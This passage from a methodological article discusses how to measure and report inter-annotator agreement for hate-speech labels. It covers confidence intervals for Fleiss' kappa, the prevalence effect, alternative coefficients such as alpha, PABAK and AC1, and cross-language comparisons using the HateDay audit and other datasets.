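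A formula can replace the bootstrap, but many researchers use the wrong one. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, explains that Fleiss's original standard errors were incorrect, and that the correction Fleiss and two colleagues published in 1979 holds only if annotators agree no more often than they would by chance. In Gwet's simulations, 95% intervals based on the 1979 formula contained the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time. Intervals based on his own formula, which measures how much posts vary in their contribution to kappa, contained it 93% to 95% of the time. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that common statistics packages still often calculate the standard error as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make intervals too narrow.

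For the ten posts in the worked example, Gwet's formula gives a standard error of 0.18 and an interval from about 0.29 to 0.98. Ten posts are far too few to distinguish fair from nearly perfect agreement. The interval can also be wide in real studies. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* reanalyses the diagnoses in Fleiss's 1971 paper and finds a kappa of 0.43, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.54.

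With 45,000 posts, the interval is much narrower because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of posts. At the label rates in the last table, the interval around a kappa of 0.50 would extend only 0.01 to 0.02 on either side, depending on how the split votes are distributed. Tonneau and colleagues do not give intervals for their kappas, but they resampled tweets to calculate one for their estimate of 225,000 hateful tweets a day (202,000 to 250,000).

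The kappa for the hateful category is less precise than the overall kappa because most posts provide almost no information about it. Suppose that, of 45,000 posts, 50 get three hateful votes, 50 get two, 150 get one and the rest get none. A majority then labels 100 posts as hateful, and the hateful category kappa is 0.50. For a label this rare, that means that when one annotator marks a post as hateful, another does so almost exactly half the time. The interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.56, several times as wide as the one for the overall kappa, because the 44,750 posts with no hateful votes barely narrow it.

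The interval gets even wider when researchers subdivide the hateful posts. In the audit, two annotators sorted the 84 to 314 hateful tweets in each sample into violent and non-violent. Kappa for the 137 hateful American tweets was 0.39. If a tenth of those were violent, roughly the average across languages, the interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.63.

### Three annotators are a small sample too

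Kappa also depends on which three annotators a project hires. A confidence interval computed by resampling posts doesn't account for this, because every resample uses labels from the same three people.

Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal, while the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 for all five, with a very wide interval from 0.20 to 0.67. Without the fifth obstetrician, kappa is 0.74, which is above the top of that interval.

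Some researchers resample the annotators as well. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating summaries of long texts, does this for average scores, and *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) does it for an agreement measure, in a simulation with seven raters. Resampling works badly for kappa with only three annotators, because 78% of the samples of three drawn with replacement will include somebody twice. The repeated annotator's labels always match, so kappa would be too high in those samples.

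A simple alternative is to calculate kappa for each pair of annotators. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts with one strict annotator, where the overall kappa was 0.71, the two who shared a standard had a kappa of 1 with each other, and each had a kappa of 0.61 with the strict one. The pairwise values show which annotator differs, but estimating how common that person's standard is among all the people the project might have hired would take more annotators.

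### Testing kappa against zero

Software often prints a significance test next to kappa. The test nearly always rules out random labelling as a plausible explanation for the agreement. In Stata's example with ten subjects, the kappa of 0.42 is 5.8 standard errors above zero, and about 2 is usually enough for significance. In the worked example, kappa for the ten posts is 4.6 standard errors above zero, even though the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.98.

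Large samples make the test even less useful. With 45,000 posts and the label rates above, a kappa of 0.01 would be almost four standard errors above zero. The result would be highly significant even though the annotators agreed barely more than expected by chance.

A kappa above zero shows only that annotators agree more than they would by labelling at random. If a project needs more agreement than that, as most projects with trained native speakers do, it should compare kappa's confidence interval with the value it needs. For example, Zapf and colleagues say that to demonstrate substantial agreement, the lower end of the interval has to be above 0.6.

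### What to publish with each kappa

A reader can judge a kappa much better if the researchers also publish the following for each language or country:

- The label counts, preferably as the number of posts with each pattern of votes. With three annotators and three labels, only ten patterns are possible, from 3-0-0 to 1-1-1.
- The category kappas, above all the one for hateful posts.
- A 95% interval for each kappa, with the method and, for a bootstrap, what the researchers resampled.
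- The number of annotators, both per post and in total, and whether the same people labelled every post.
- The individual labels from before any discussion or correction, with an anonymous code for each annotator.

The ten pattern counts fit on one line of a table and are enough to recalculate the overall kappa, the category kappas and the intervals, if the posts were sampled one by one. If a project drew posts in two ways, as the audit did, it should give the counts for each sample. Researchers seem most likely to forget the intervals. Zapf and colleagues checked 52 articles that reported kappa or alpha in leading epidemiology journals, and 18 gave no interval.

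However, readers need the individual labels to compare annotators or to spot one whose standard changed partway through. The individual labels also show which votes went into kappa. The dataset description that Tonneau and colleagues updated in November 2025 still lists no column for individual votes. It lists two versions of the hateful label, with and without political hate, which could give different kappas. The 2026 paper also mentions a separate replication archive with the "human annotations", but does not specify whether these are the three original votes or only the final labels.

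## Choosing an agreement measure when most posts are neutral

Fleiss' kappa usually falls as one label comes to dominate, even if the annotators disagree on the same number of posts. This "prevalence effect" is strong in a random sample of tweets, where nearly all are neutral. Several other coefficients largely remove the effect and give much higher values for the same labels, but statisticians have argued for decades about whether that is an improvement.

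### How the share of neutral labels changes kappa

Tonneau and colleagues reported that 93.4% of the HateDay votes were unanimous, 6.4% split two to one, and 0.2% split three ways. These shares give an observed agreement of 0.955, but they aren't enough to calculate kappa, which also depends on chance agreement and therefore on how many of the labels were neutral. The table keeps the three shares constant, assumes that 0.7% of labels were hateful, and varies the split of the rest between neutral and offensive.

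| Neutral labels | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Tweets per 1,000 that all three call offensive or all three call hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.923 | 0.42 | about 7 |
| 94% | 0.886 | 0.61 | about 27 |
| 92% | 0.852 | 0.70 | about 47 |

(The last column also assumes that half of the two-to-one splits have one non-neutral vote and the other half have two.)

This illustration does not recompute HateDay's kappa, because the 93.4% is an average over twelve samples with different neutral shares. Still, changing the neutral share by four percentage points is enough to move kappa from the bottom of Landis and Koch's "moderate" band to the middle of "substantial".

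The last column shows why. In every row, the annotators disagree on 66 of 1,000 tweets. In the top row, they agree that only about 7 tweets are offensive or hateful, so they have more than nine disputes for each of these. In the bottom row, they agree that about 47 are, so they have fewer than one and a half disputes for each. The bottom row is much better evidence that the annotators can identify abuse, although the percentage agreement is the same.

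For *HateModerate* (2023), a dataset for testing hate-speech detectors against platforms' rules, annotators checked whether posts matched a written guideline. They agreed in 89.6% of cases for the hateful posts and 91.2% for the non-hateful ones, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.52 for the hateful posts, compared with 0.81 for the others. If the percentages are ordinary pairwise agreement, chance agreement was about 0.78 for the hateful posts and 0.54 for the others. The annotators probably gave the same answer for nearly all the hateful posts, which left less room to agree beyond chance.

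### Why a team can pass its pilot and then score lower

HateDay's annotators passed a pilot with a high share of hateful posts. A team that does this can get a much lower kappa on random tweets, even if it labels them just as carefully.

Suppose annotators only have to decide whether a post is abusive. Each recognises 85% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The next table gives the results for samples with different proportions of abusive posts.

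| Abusive posts in the sample | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 92% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 94% | 0.67 |
| 3% | 95% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.25 |

These annotators would barely pass a pilot in which half the posts were abusive. On a random sample with 3% abuse, their kappa would be 0.47, even though their raw agreement would be ten percentage points higher than in the pilot.

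This happens because wrong flags make up a large share of all flags when abuse is rare. In 10,000 pilot posts, half of them abusive, each annotator correctly flags 4,250 posts and wrongly flags 100. In 10,000 random posts, each correctly flags 255 and wrongly flags 194. A second annotator would usually confirm a correct flag but would repeat a wrong one only 2% of the time.

The drop is not inevitable, because harmless posts in a hate-speech dataset are often harder to judge than harmless posts on ordinary Twitter. Many were collected with keywords and contain slurs or insults, while a random tweet is more likely to be about an everyday topic. If the annotators wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the harmless random posts, kappa at 3% abuse would be 0.71, about the same as in the pilot. If they still wrongly flagged 2% but recognized 95% of the abuse instead of 85%, kappa would rise only from 0.47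 to 0.55. A team that scores poorly on random posts should therefore look first at which harmless posts its annotators are flagging.

Prevalence probably explains part of the gap between the 0.7 threshold and the audit's overall kappa of 0.50, but estimating how much would require the labels from both stages. A project could measure the effect by ending its pilot with a large batch of random posts. A small batch would not be enough, since 100 random tweets might contain only three or four abusive ones.

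### The alternatives and their chance terms

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, writes the main coefficients in the same form as Fleiss' kappa. For the same complete set of labels, they differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. The table uses the HateDay vote shares of 94% neutral, 5.3% offensive and 0.7% hateful.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement for k labels | Chance term | Result |
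|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Sum of the squared label shares | 0.886 | 0.61 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (nominal) | The same, but drawing two labels without replacement | 0.886 | 0.61 |
| Randolph's kappa, or PABAK | 1/k | 0.333 | 0.93 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by k − 1 | 0.057 | 0.95 |

Cohen's kappa is missing from the table because its chance term requires each annotator's own label rates.

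**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two annotators. To calculate chance agreement, researchers multiply the two annotators' shares for each label and add up the products. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, one annotator marked 100 as abusive, and the strict annotator marked those and 100 more. They agree on 90% of posts, and chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, so Cohen's kappa is 0.62. Fleiss' kappa pools the two annotators' labels before calculating chance agreement and comes to 0.61. The two measures are usually this close unless annotators use the labels at very different rates, and the prevalence effect applies to both.

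With three annotators, researchers can calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair and average the results. In the audit, Tonneau and colleagues used Cohen's kappa only for the split into violent and non-violent hate, where kappa was 0.65 with all samples pooled.

**Krippendorff's alpha** in its nominal form, which treats all disagreements as equally serious, is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa when no labels are missing. It is higher by (1 − kappa) divided by the total number of labels. In the worked example, with ten posts, 30 labels and a kappa of 0.64, alpha is 0.65. For a pilot of 100 posts with three annotators, the difference is about 0.001. Switching to nominal alpha therefore leaves the effect of prevalence almost unchanged. Unlike the Fleiss formula, though, alpha can use a post that has only two of its three labels.

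The ordinal form of alpha counts some disagreements as worse than others. It compares the average squared distance between labels on the same post with the average squared distance between all labels in the dataset. The distance between two labels grows with the number of votes between them on the scale. If the order is neutral, offensive, hateful, ordinal alpha for the ten posts is 0.79 instead of 0.65, because all three disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

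*Explain the Flag* used a similar approach with an interval form of alpha, in which the researchers choose the distances between labels. They scored "no" as 0, the middle label as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, which makes sense for degrees of certainty about one question. Hateful, offensive and neutral fit a scale less well. A polite call to ban a group from public office is hateful without being rude, so annotators may well disagree about whether it is hateful or neutral. Ordinal alpha would also treat confusing hateful with offensive, the serious mistake under Twitter's policy, as a minor disagreement between adjacent labels.

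**Randolph's free-marginal kappa** assumes that a guessing annotator would choose each label equally often, so chance agreement is always one divided by the number of labels, or 1/3 for three labels. It rescales observed agreement and does not depend on how the labels are distributed. With three annotators and three labels, it equals the share of unanimous posts minus half the share of three-way splits. For HateDay, that is 0.934 − 0.001 = 0.933.

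**The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa**, or PABAK, uses the same chance term. "Bias" here means that annotators use a label at different rates, not that they are prejudiced. Researchers mostly calculate PABAK for yes-or-no questions, where it is twice the observed agreement minus one. Observed agreement of 97% then always gives a PABAK of 0.94, whether the annotators were good at finding the rare cases or found none.

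PABAK would be above 0.94 for both the scam and adult-content labels in the audit, almost completely hiding the gap between their Fleiss' kappas of 0.25 and 0.71.

**Gwet's AC1** is based on the idea that annotators guess on only some posts. For a yes-or-no question, Gwet assumes that two annotators agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing. He estimates how often someone is guessing from how evenly the labels are split. If half the labels are "yes", they could all be guesses, but if 95% are "no", most of them can't be, because random guesses would split about evenly. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" labels, and half of that gives the chance term, 2p(1 − p).

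With two labels, the chance term in AC1 is one minus the chance term in Fleiss' kappa. The two coefficients are equal when the labels are evenly split and diverge as one label becomes more common. When 95% of labels are "no", chance agreement is 0.905 under Fleiss' kappa and 0.095 under AC1. In the HateDay illustration, AC1 stays at 0.95 at neutral shares of 92%, 94% and 96%, while Fleiss' kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.42.

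For any complete set of labels, AC1 is at least as high as Randolph's kappa, which is at least as high as Fleiss' kappa. A team that chooses a coefficient after seeing the results can therefore report much higher agreement from the same labels.

### The Gab Hate Corpus

For *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022), at least three annotators labelled each of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) lists Fleiss' kappa and PABAK for the three main labels. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated back from those figures.

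| Label | Fleiss' kappa | PABAK | Raw agreement | If one annotator applies the label, how often another does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human degradation | 0.23 | 0.67 | 84% | 32% |
| Calls for violence | 0.28 | 0.97 | 98–99% | 29% |
| Vulgar or offensive | 0.30 | 0.79 | 90% | 36% |

When one annotator labelled a post as a call for violence, another annotator of the same post agreed less than a third of the time. The PABAK for calls for violence is still 0.97, because only about 1% of the labels were positive and annotators agreed on the many posts that nobody thought were violent. For someone training a classifier to detect calls for violence, the kappa of 0.28 is a much better indication of how unreliable the positive labels are.

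*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), which labels moral language in Reddit posts, also reports both kappa and PABAK. Most of its kappas are low, which the paper attributes to the rarity of positive labels, and it describes agreement as medium to high after the PABAK adjustment. Rarity may well explain much of the difference. But a high PABAK doesn't show that annotators agree on the positive cases, because it could be just as high if they agreed only on the negative ones.

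### African-language datasets with two different kappas

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. They reported Randolph's kappa, which ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. They chose this measure because it suits tasks with several annotators, but Fleiss' kappa also suits such tasks.

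Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, used most of the same datasets to study how classifiers can learn from groups of like-minded annotators. For each language, they report the share of unanimous tweets and a figure they call Cohen's kappa. They calculate kappa for pairs of annotators on the posts both labelled, but do not explain how they combined the pairs into one figure. The result should be fairly close to Fleiss' kappa when annotators use the labels at similar rates, but it is a different coefficient from the one in AfriHate.

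The table covers six languages in which three annotators labelled each tweet. The label shares, unanimity rates and Cohen's kappas are from Belay and colleagues, and Randolph's kappas are from Muhammad and colleagues.

| Language | Hateful / abusive / neutral | Unanimous | Randolph's kappa | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1% / 31% / 68% | 76% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Igbo | 8% / 68% / 24% | 81% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
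| Kinyarwanda | 27% / 24% / 49% | 80% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Twi | 11% / 84% / 5% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| isiXhosa | 8% / 42% / 50% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| isiZulu | 5% / 43% / 52% | 81% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Randolph's kappa is almost the same as the unanimity rate in every row, as expected from the arithmetic for three annotators and three labels. The small differences probably arise because the two papers used slightly different versions of some datasets. For example, the Hausa version that Belay and colleagues used has over 1,500 more tweets than the one in AfriHate.

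Hausa and Twi show the prevalence effect. Annotators were unanimous about equally often in both, but Cohen's kappa is 0.65 for Hausa and 0.48 for Twi. In Twi, 84% of the tweets are abusive, so two annotators who both mark nearly everything as abusive would agree most of the time. Any dominant label has this effect, not just neutral. The choice of coefficient also changes how the languages rank, with Twi well above isiXhosa on Randolph's kappa but below it on Cohen's.

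The two coefficients are nearly equal for Kinyarwanda, where the labels are spread most evenly. The choice of measure therefore matters much less for a dataset with many examples of every label than for a random sample.

Tigrinya offers a useful check on which coefficient Belay and colleagues computed. Their kappa is 0.51, higher than the Randolph's kappa of 0.46 in AfriHate. Fleiss' kappa can't be higher than Randolph's for the same labels, so either the labels differ or averaging over pairs raised the figure. Both are possible, since their Tigrinya dataset has about 400 fewer tweets than AfriHate's.

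AfriHate's range of 0.46 to 0.81 and the audit's 0.36 to 0.65 do not show that the African-language annotators agreed more, because the AfriHate figures are Randolph's kappas and the audit's are Fleiss'. On Randolph's kappa, HateDay as a whole would score 0.93, above every language in AfriHate, but that would not show that its annotators were better, because most of its tweets were easy to label. Muhammad and colleagues collected AfriHate's tweets mainly by searching for abusive keywords, controversial topics and particular accounts. They also released the individual labels, so other researchers can calculate whichever coefficient they need.

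### Is a low kappa at high agreement a defect?

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made the best-known case against kappa in 1990, in a pair of papers called *High Agreement but Low Kappa*. They considered it a paradox that two raters could agree on nearly every case and still get a low kappa because most cases were of one kind. Gwet agrees and gives an example in which two raters sort 125 people as positive or negative. Both say "positive" for 118 people, and they disagree about the other 7. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Gwet's AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

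Gwet's theoretical argument is that kappa can change even when the raters do not. Suppose two annotators each independently know the right answer for 90% of posts, whether abusive or harmless, and flip a coin for the rest. They will agree on 90.5% of posts however common abuse is. Fleiss' kappa is 0.81 if half the posts are abusive, but only 0.14 if 1% are. Gwet defines true reliability by removing all agreements that involve a guess and taking the share of the remaining posts on which the annotators agree. In this example, true reliability is 0.90 at any prevalence, and AC1 is very close to it at 1% abuse, with a value of 0.89.

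Defenders of kappa reply that agreement on the rare category is what needs testing. Artstein and Poesio argue in their survey of agreement measures that when the data are skewed, agreement on the common category is easy to reach and shows little about whether annotators can make the distinction. In Gwet's example of 125 people, one rater called two people negative and the other called five people negative, but they never chose the same person. If "negative" meant "hateful", the raters would not have agreed on any hateful post. Kappa reflects this failure, but AC1 is 0.94, so a reader who saw only AC1 would miss it.

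The two annotators in the first section who never marked the same tweet as hateful have a kappa of about zero but a PABAK of 0.988 and an AC1 of 0.994.

In the coin-flipping example with 1% abuse, each annotator flags 590 of 10,000 posts, but only 95 of those are abusive. When one annotator flags a post, the other does so less than 20% of the time. AC1 correctly reflects that the annotators usually know the answer, but most of their abusive labels are wrong, so the kappa of 0.14 is a better guide to how useful the labels would be for training a classifier.

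AC1 also depends on an assumption that fits hate-speech labelling poorly. Gwet assumes that a guess is equally likely to fall into either category, though he acknowledges that this may not always be true. A tired annotator going through 45,000 tweets, nearly all of them neutral, is much more likely to guess "neutral" than to pick a category at random. Three annotators who did this throughout would agree almost perfectly, and AC1 would be close to 1, as if nearly all of their agreement were genuine.

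The critics are still right that a low kappa on a skewed sample does not prove that annotators were careless, and that kappas from samples with different label shares are not directly comparable. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately. In Gwet's example, 97% of the "positive" labels matched the other rater's label, but none of the "negative" labels did.

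Because hateful labels are rare, the share of them that another annotator matches is almost identical to the category kappa. Critics and defenders of kappa can therefore look at practically the same number, which largely resolves their dispute for hate speech. Statisticians still propose general-purpose corrections, such as the one in *Coefficient Lambda for Interrater Agreement Among Multiple Raters* (2025), but a single number for all the labels can hide a failure on the rarest one.

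### A rule for choosing

For three-way hate-speech labels, Fleiss' kappa is a sound default as long as the category kappa for the hateful label appears beside it. If the two kappas differ, the one for the hateful label should decide whether the hateful labels are good enough to use. Some projects need a different coefficient:

- If some labels are missing, or the number of annotators varies between posts, nominal alpha is the natural replacement for Fleiss' kappa.
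- If there are only two annotators, Cohen's kappa is fine, and a large gap between it and Fleiss' kappa is a sign that they use the labels at different rates.
- If annotators rate posts on a real scale, such as offensiveness from one to six, ordinal alpha is better because it distinguishes near misses from large disagreements.
- If a journal or an earlier study requires PABAK, Randolph's kappa or AC1, it should appear beside Fleiss' kappa and never instead of it. The first two add nothing for a reader who already has the raw agreement and the number of labels.

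The team should choose the coefficient before labelling starts and name it wherever it reports a value. A pilot threshold such as "agreement of at least 0.7" should also specify the coefficient and the kind of sample. With 96% neutral labels, the HateDay votes would miss that threshold on Fleiss' kappa (0.42) but meet it on AC1 (0.95).

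## Comparing kappa across languages

The audit's overall kappa is 0.50, but the values differ greatly between languages. Tonneau and colleagues report the following kappas for the eight languages, each based on 45,000 tweets.

| Language | Fleiss' kappa | Landis and Koch's name | Hateful share of random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.651 | substantial | 0.50% |
| German | 0.620 | substantial | 0.25% |
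| French | 0.510 | moderate | 0.60% |
| Indonesian | 0.427 | moderate | 0.12% |
| Arabic | 0.426 | moderate | 0.25% |
| English | 0.422 | moderate | 0.19% |
| Portuguese | 0.379 | fair | 0.11% |
| Spanish | 0.363 | fair | 0.32% |

The mean kappa across languages is 0.47, a little below the overall figure because kappas were higher in the four country samples. Tonneau and colleagues describe agreement as "moderate and broadly consistent across contexts". "Moderate" fairly describes the average, but "broadly consistent" is generous because the values span three of Landis and Koch's bands and half the languages fall outside the moderate one.

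The bands exaggerate some differences. Portuguese and English are in different bands, but their kappas are closer than those of English and French, which are in the same band. With 45,000 tweets per language, sampling error is probably no more than 0.02 either way, so Indonesian, Arabic and English are effectively tied, and Portuguese and Spanish may be too. The gap of 0.29 between Turkish and Spanish is far too large to be sampling error.

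### How much prevalence could explain

Kappa tends to be lower where abuse is rarer, but the shares of hateful tweets in the table fit this pattern only loosely. Their correlation with kappa is 0.54, and with eight languages a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. German and Arabic have the same share, but their kappas differ by 0.19. Spanish has the third-highest share and the lowest kappa.

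However, this is a weak test because hateful labels carry only a few percent of the weight in a three-way kappa. The share of offensive tweets matters much more, and the hateful share predicts it poorly because the ratio between the two varies widely across languages.

As a rough calculation, suppose annotators in every language recognise 85% of abusive tweets and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, as in the earlier pilot example. Their kappa would be 0.36 if 1.8% of the tweets were abusive and 0.65 if 8.5% were. Equally good teams could therefore have produced the Spanish and Turkish kappas, but only if abuse was almost five times as common in the Turkish sample.

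The Turkish sample had far more adult content than the others. Annotators checked roughly 10,000 random tweets per language and found 545 adult tweets in Turkish and between 37 and 185 in each of the other languages. Five months later, 395 of the 545 had disappeared from Twitter, which suggests that many were spam. If the annotators also marked sexually explicit spam as offensive, the Turkish team had many offensive tweets that were easy to label, which would have raised its kappa. This explanation doesn't work for German, which had only 73 adult tweets and a kappa almost as high. The released data could be used to count the offensive tweets in each language and check how much of the spread in kappa prevalence explains.

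### Team make-up and dialect

In the 2025 version of the HateDay paper, Tonneau and colleagues describe the annotators for each language, though the audit's teams may have been different. The Turkish, German, Indonesian and Spanish-language teams each came from a single country. The French team consisted of two French citizens and a Canadian, and the Portuguese team of two Brazilians and a Mexican who had learned European Portuguese. The Arabic and English teams each had members from three countries.

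Assuming the teams stayed the same, the single-country teams averaged a kappa of 0.52 in the audit and the mixed teams averaged 0.43. This is weak evidence that mixed teams agree less, because randomly dividing the eight languages into two groups of four would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time.

It may matter more whether annotators come from the same places as the people whose tweets they read. The German and Turkish teams probably read mostly tweets from their own countries, while the Mexican team labelled tweets from the whole Spanish-speaking world. In Spain, for example, *coger* is the everyday verb for catching a bus, but in Mexico it is a vulgar word for having sex. Three Mexicans who all misread a tweet from Spain in the same way would still agree. Kappa falls only if some of them recognise the foreign usage and others don't, or if they differ over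 what to do when they are unsure.

Indonesian doesn't fit this explanation well. An Indonesian team labelled tweets that presumably came mostly from Indonesia, but its kappa was almost identical to that of the Arabic team, whose members grew up with quite different dialects.

Mixing languages within a post may lower agreement more than dialect does. In *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for Tamil comments, 0.67 for English ones and 0.54 for comments that mixed the two. The audit assigned each tweet to one language using Twitter's automatic detection, so some of its samples may contain many mixed tweets. Researchers could test whether mixing lowers agreement by calculating kappa separately for tweets with and without words from a second language.

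### The same languages on other labels

If a team was careless, or its language was hard to label in general, its kappa should be low for every kind of label. This can be checked against the audit's other labelling tasks.

| Language | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Adult content | Scam | Violent or non-violent hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
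| French | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

(The last column shows Cohen's kappa for two annotators on between 84 and 314 hateful tweets per language, so it is much less precise than the others.)

The ranking of the languages by kappa changes from task to task. German is second on the main task but sixth on both adult content and scams. Arabic is fifth on the main task, second on adult content and first on scams. Across the eight languages, kappa on the main task correlates at only 0.37 with kappa for adult content and at −0.26 with kappa for scams. The number of scam and adult tweets also varied by language, which explains some of the changes in ranking. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile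 with the idea that Spanish or Portuguese is simply a difficult language to label.

Spanish has the lowest kappa on both tasks that involve hate but is about average on adult content. A project with these results should check how its Spanish annotators understood the rules on abuse before questioning their diligence.

### Other multilingual datasets

Studies of other languages have produced kappas and alphas from 0.15 to 0.85. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked annotators and which posts they used.

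Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, collected about 13,000 tweets in English, French and Arabic. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet for how direct its hostility was, what form the hostility took, which group it targeted and why, and how the tweet made them feel. The average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for English, 0.24 for French and 0.20 for Arabic. These values are much lower than the audit's, but the task was also much harder, because the workers chose from long lists of labels and two careful readers can easily differ over whether a tweet makes them angry or sad.

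English had the lowest agreement of the three languages, even though the Arabic tweets mixed Modern Standard Arabic with several dialects. The way the tweets were collected may explain this. The researchers first searched for roughly equivalent phrases in each language, then revised the searches three times to include topics that provoke arguments in each, such as illegal immigration in English and "Islamo-leftism" in French. The resulting collections were quite different. Of the tweets labelled for directness, 89% were indirect in English, compared with 31% in French and in Arabic. Indirect attacks often rely on humour or metaphor, so the English tweets were probably the hardest to label. A category that covers 89% of the tweets also leaves less room for agreement beyond chance.

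*Multilingual Hate Speech Modeling by Leveraging Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (Grigor, Evkoski and Kralj Novak, 2024) reports almost no difference in agreement between languages. The data came from IMSyPP, a European research project in which two annotators labelled each post as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Ordinal alpha was 0.58 for English YouTube comments, 0.57 for Italian YouTube comments and 0.57 for Slovenian tweets, and raw agreement was 83%, 82% and 79% respectively. The project followed the same annotation process in each language, which may partly explain the similar scores. Abuse was also common enough to limit the prevalence effect, since about 40% of the labels in the combined training data were not "acceptable".

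The highest kappa, 0.85, comes from SEAHateCheck. Ng and colleagues had native speakers trained in linguistics check 16,415 test sentences in four Southeast Asian languages. Most of the sentences were short and blunt, such as an Indonesian threat to keep attacking Muslims until they leave. All four languages used the same 655 templates, so the content was matched much better than in the audit, but differences between languages are hard to detect when annotators agree on nearly everything. The result does show that native speakers can agree very closely in all four languages, including Indonesian, when a sentence's meaning is clear. The audit's 0.43 for Indonesian tweets therefore probably has more to do with the tweets, the team or the rarity of abuse than with the language.

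| Source | Agreement | Labels | Annotators per post | Posts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues (audit) | 0.36 to 0.65 | Three | 3 | Random and popular tweets | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ousidhoum and colleagues | English 0.15, French 0.24, Arabic 0.20 | Several questions | 5 | Tweets found by searching | Alpha, averaged |
| Grigor and colleagues | English 0.58, Italian 0.57, Slovenian 0.57 | Four, ordered | 2 | YouTube comments and tweets | Ordinal alpha |
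| Ng and colleagues | 0.85 for four languages together | Hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical | 3 | Purpose-written sentences | Fleiss' kappa |
| *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* | English 0.83, Urdu 0.80, Spanish 0.82 | Two | 3 | Tweets found by keyword | Fleiss' kappa |

No two rows use the same combination of labels, posts and measure, so comparing Slovenian in one row with Arabic in another makes little sense. Comparisons within a row are safer, but only if the posts in each language are similar. The table omits AfriHate because its values are Randolph's kappas. Muhammad and colleagues also attribute some of their highest values to how they preselected tweets.

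Agreement is higher for French than for English in both studies in the table that cover the two languages, and also in *Explain the Flag*, where alpha was 0.74 for French and 0.54 for English. These three studies used different labels and different annotators, which makes the pattern more interesting than a single large gap. But if the order were random, the same language would still score higher in all three studies one time in four. English tweets come from many more countries, and often from people writing in a second language, which could make them harder for any small team to label.

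*From Languages to Geographies* describes a dataset in which agreement was also higher for German than for English. Annotators gave the same label to 96% of the German posts that were labelled twice and to 72% of the English ones. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so the difference may simply reflect less hate in the German posts.

### Why English, Urdu and Spanish scored 0.80 or higher

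The Spanish kappa in the 2025 English–Urdu–Spanish dataset is 0.82, more than twice the audit's 0.36. Both projects used three native speakers and Fleiss' kappa but differed in almost everything else that affects agreement.

The largest difference is probably class balance. In the 2025 dataset, 47% of the English tweets, 51% of the Urdu and 44% of the Spanish were hateful, so chance agreement was about 50%. Calculated from the kappas, the agreement between pairs of annotators was 90% to 92%, compared with about 95.5% in HateDay. The 2025 annotators therefore disagreed on a larger share of tweets than HateDay's did, even though their kappas are much higher.

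Class balance alone could produce a gap of this size. If each annotator mislabelled 5% of abusive tweets and 5% of harmless ones, kappa would be 0.81 in an evenly split sample but only 0.33 in one with 3% abuse. The real drop would probably be smaller, since random harmless tweets are usually easier to label.

Annotators in the 2025 project also had an easier task. They chose only between hateful and not hateful, and the definition of hateful covered insults and general hostility as well as attacks on protected groups. One of the project's examples of a hateful tweet wishes death on unspecified people for "screwing everything up". Under the audit's definitions, this tweet would be offensive rather than hateful, because it doesn't attack a protected group. The 2025 annotators therefore never had to separate hateful posts from offensive ones. Merging those two labels in the audit would barely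 change its kappa, since hateful labels carry so little weight there. But in a collection where nearly half the tweets are abusive, annotators would often have to make that distinction, and removing it could raise agreement a lot.

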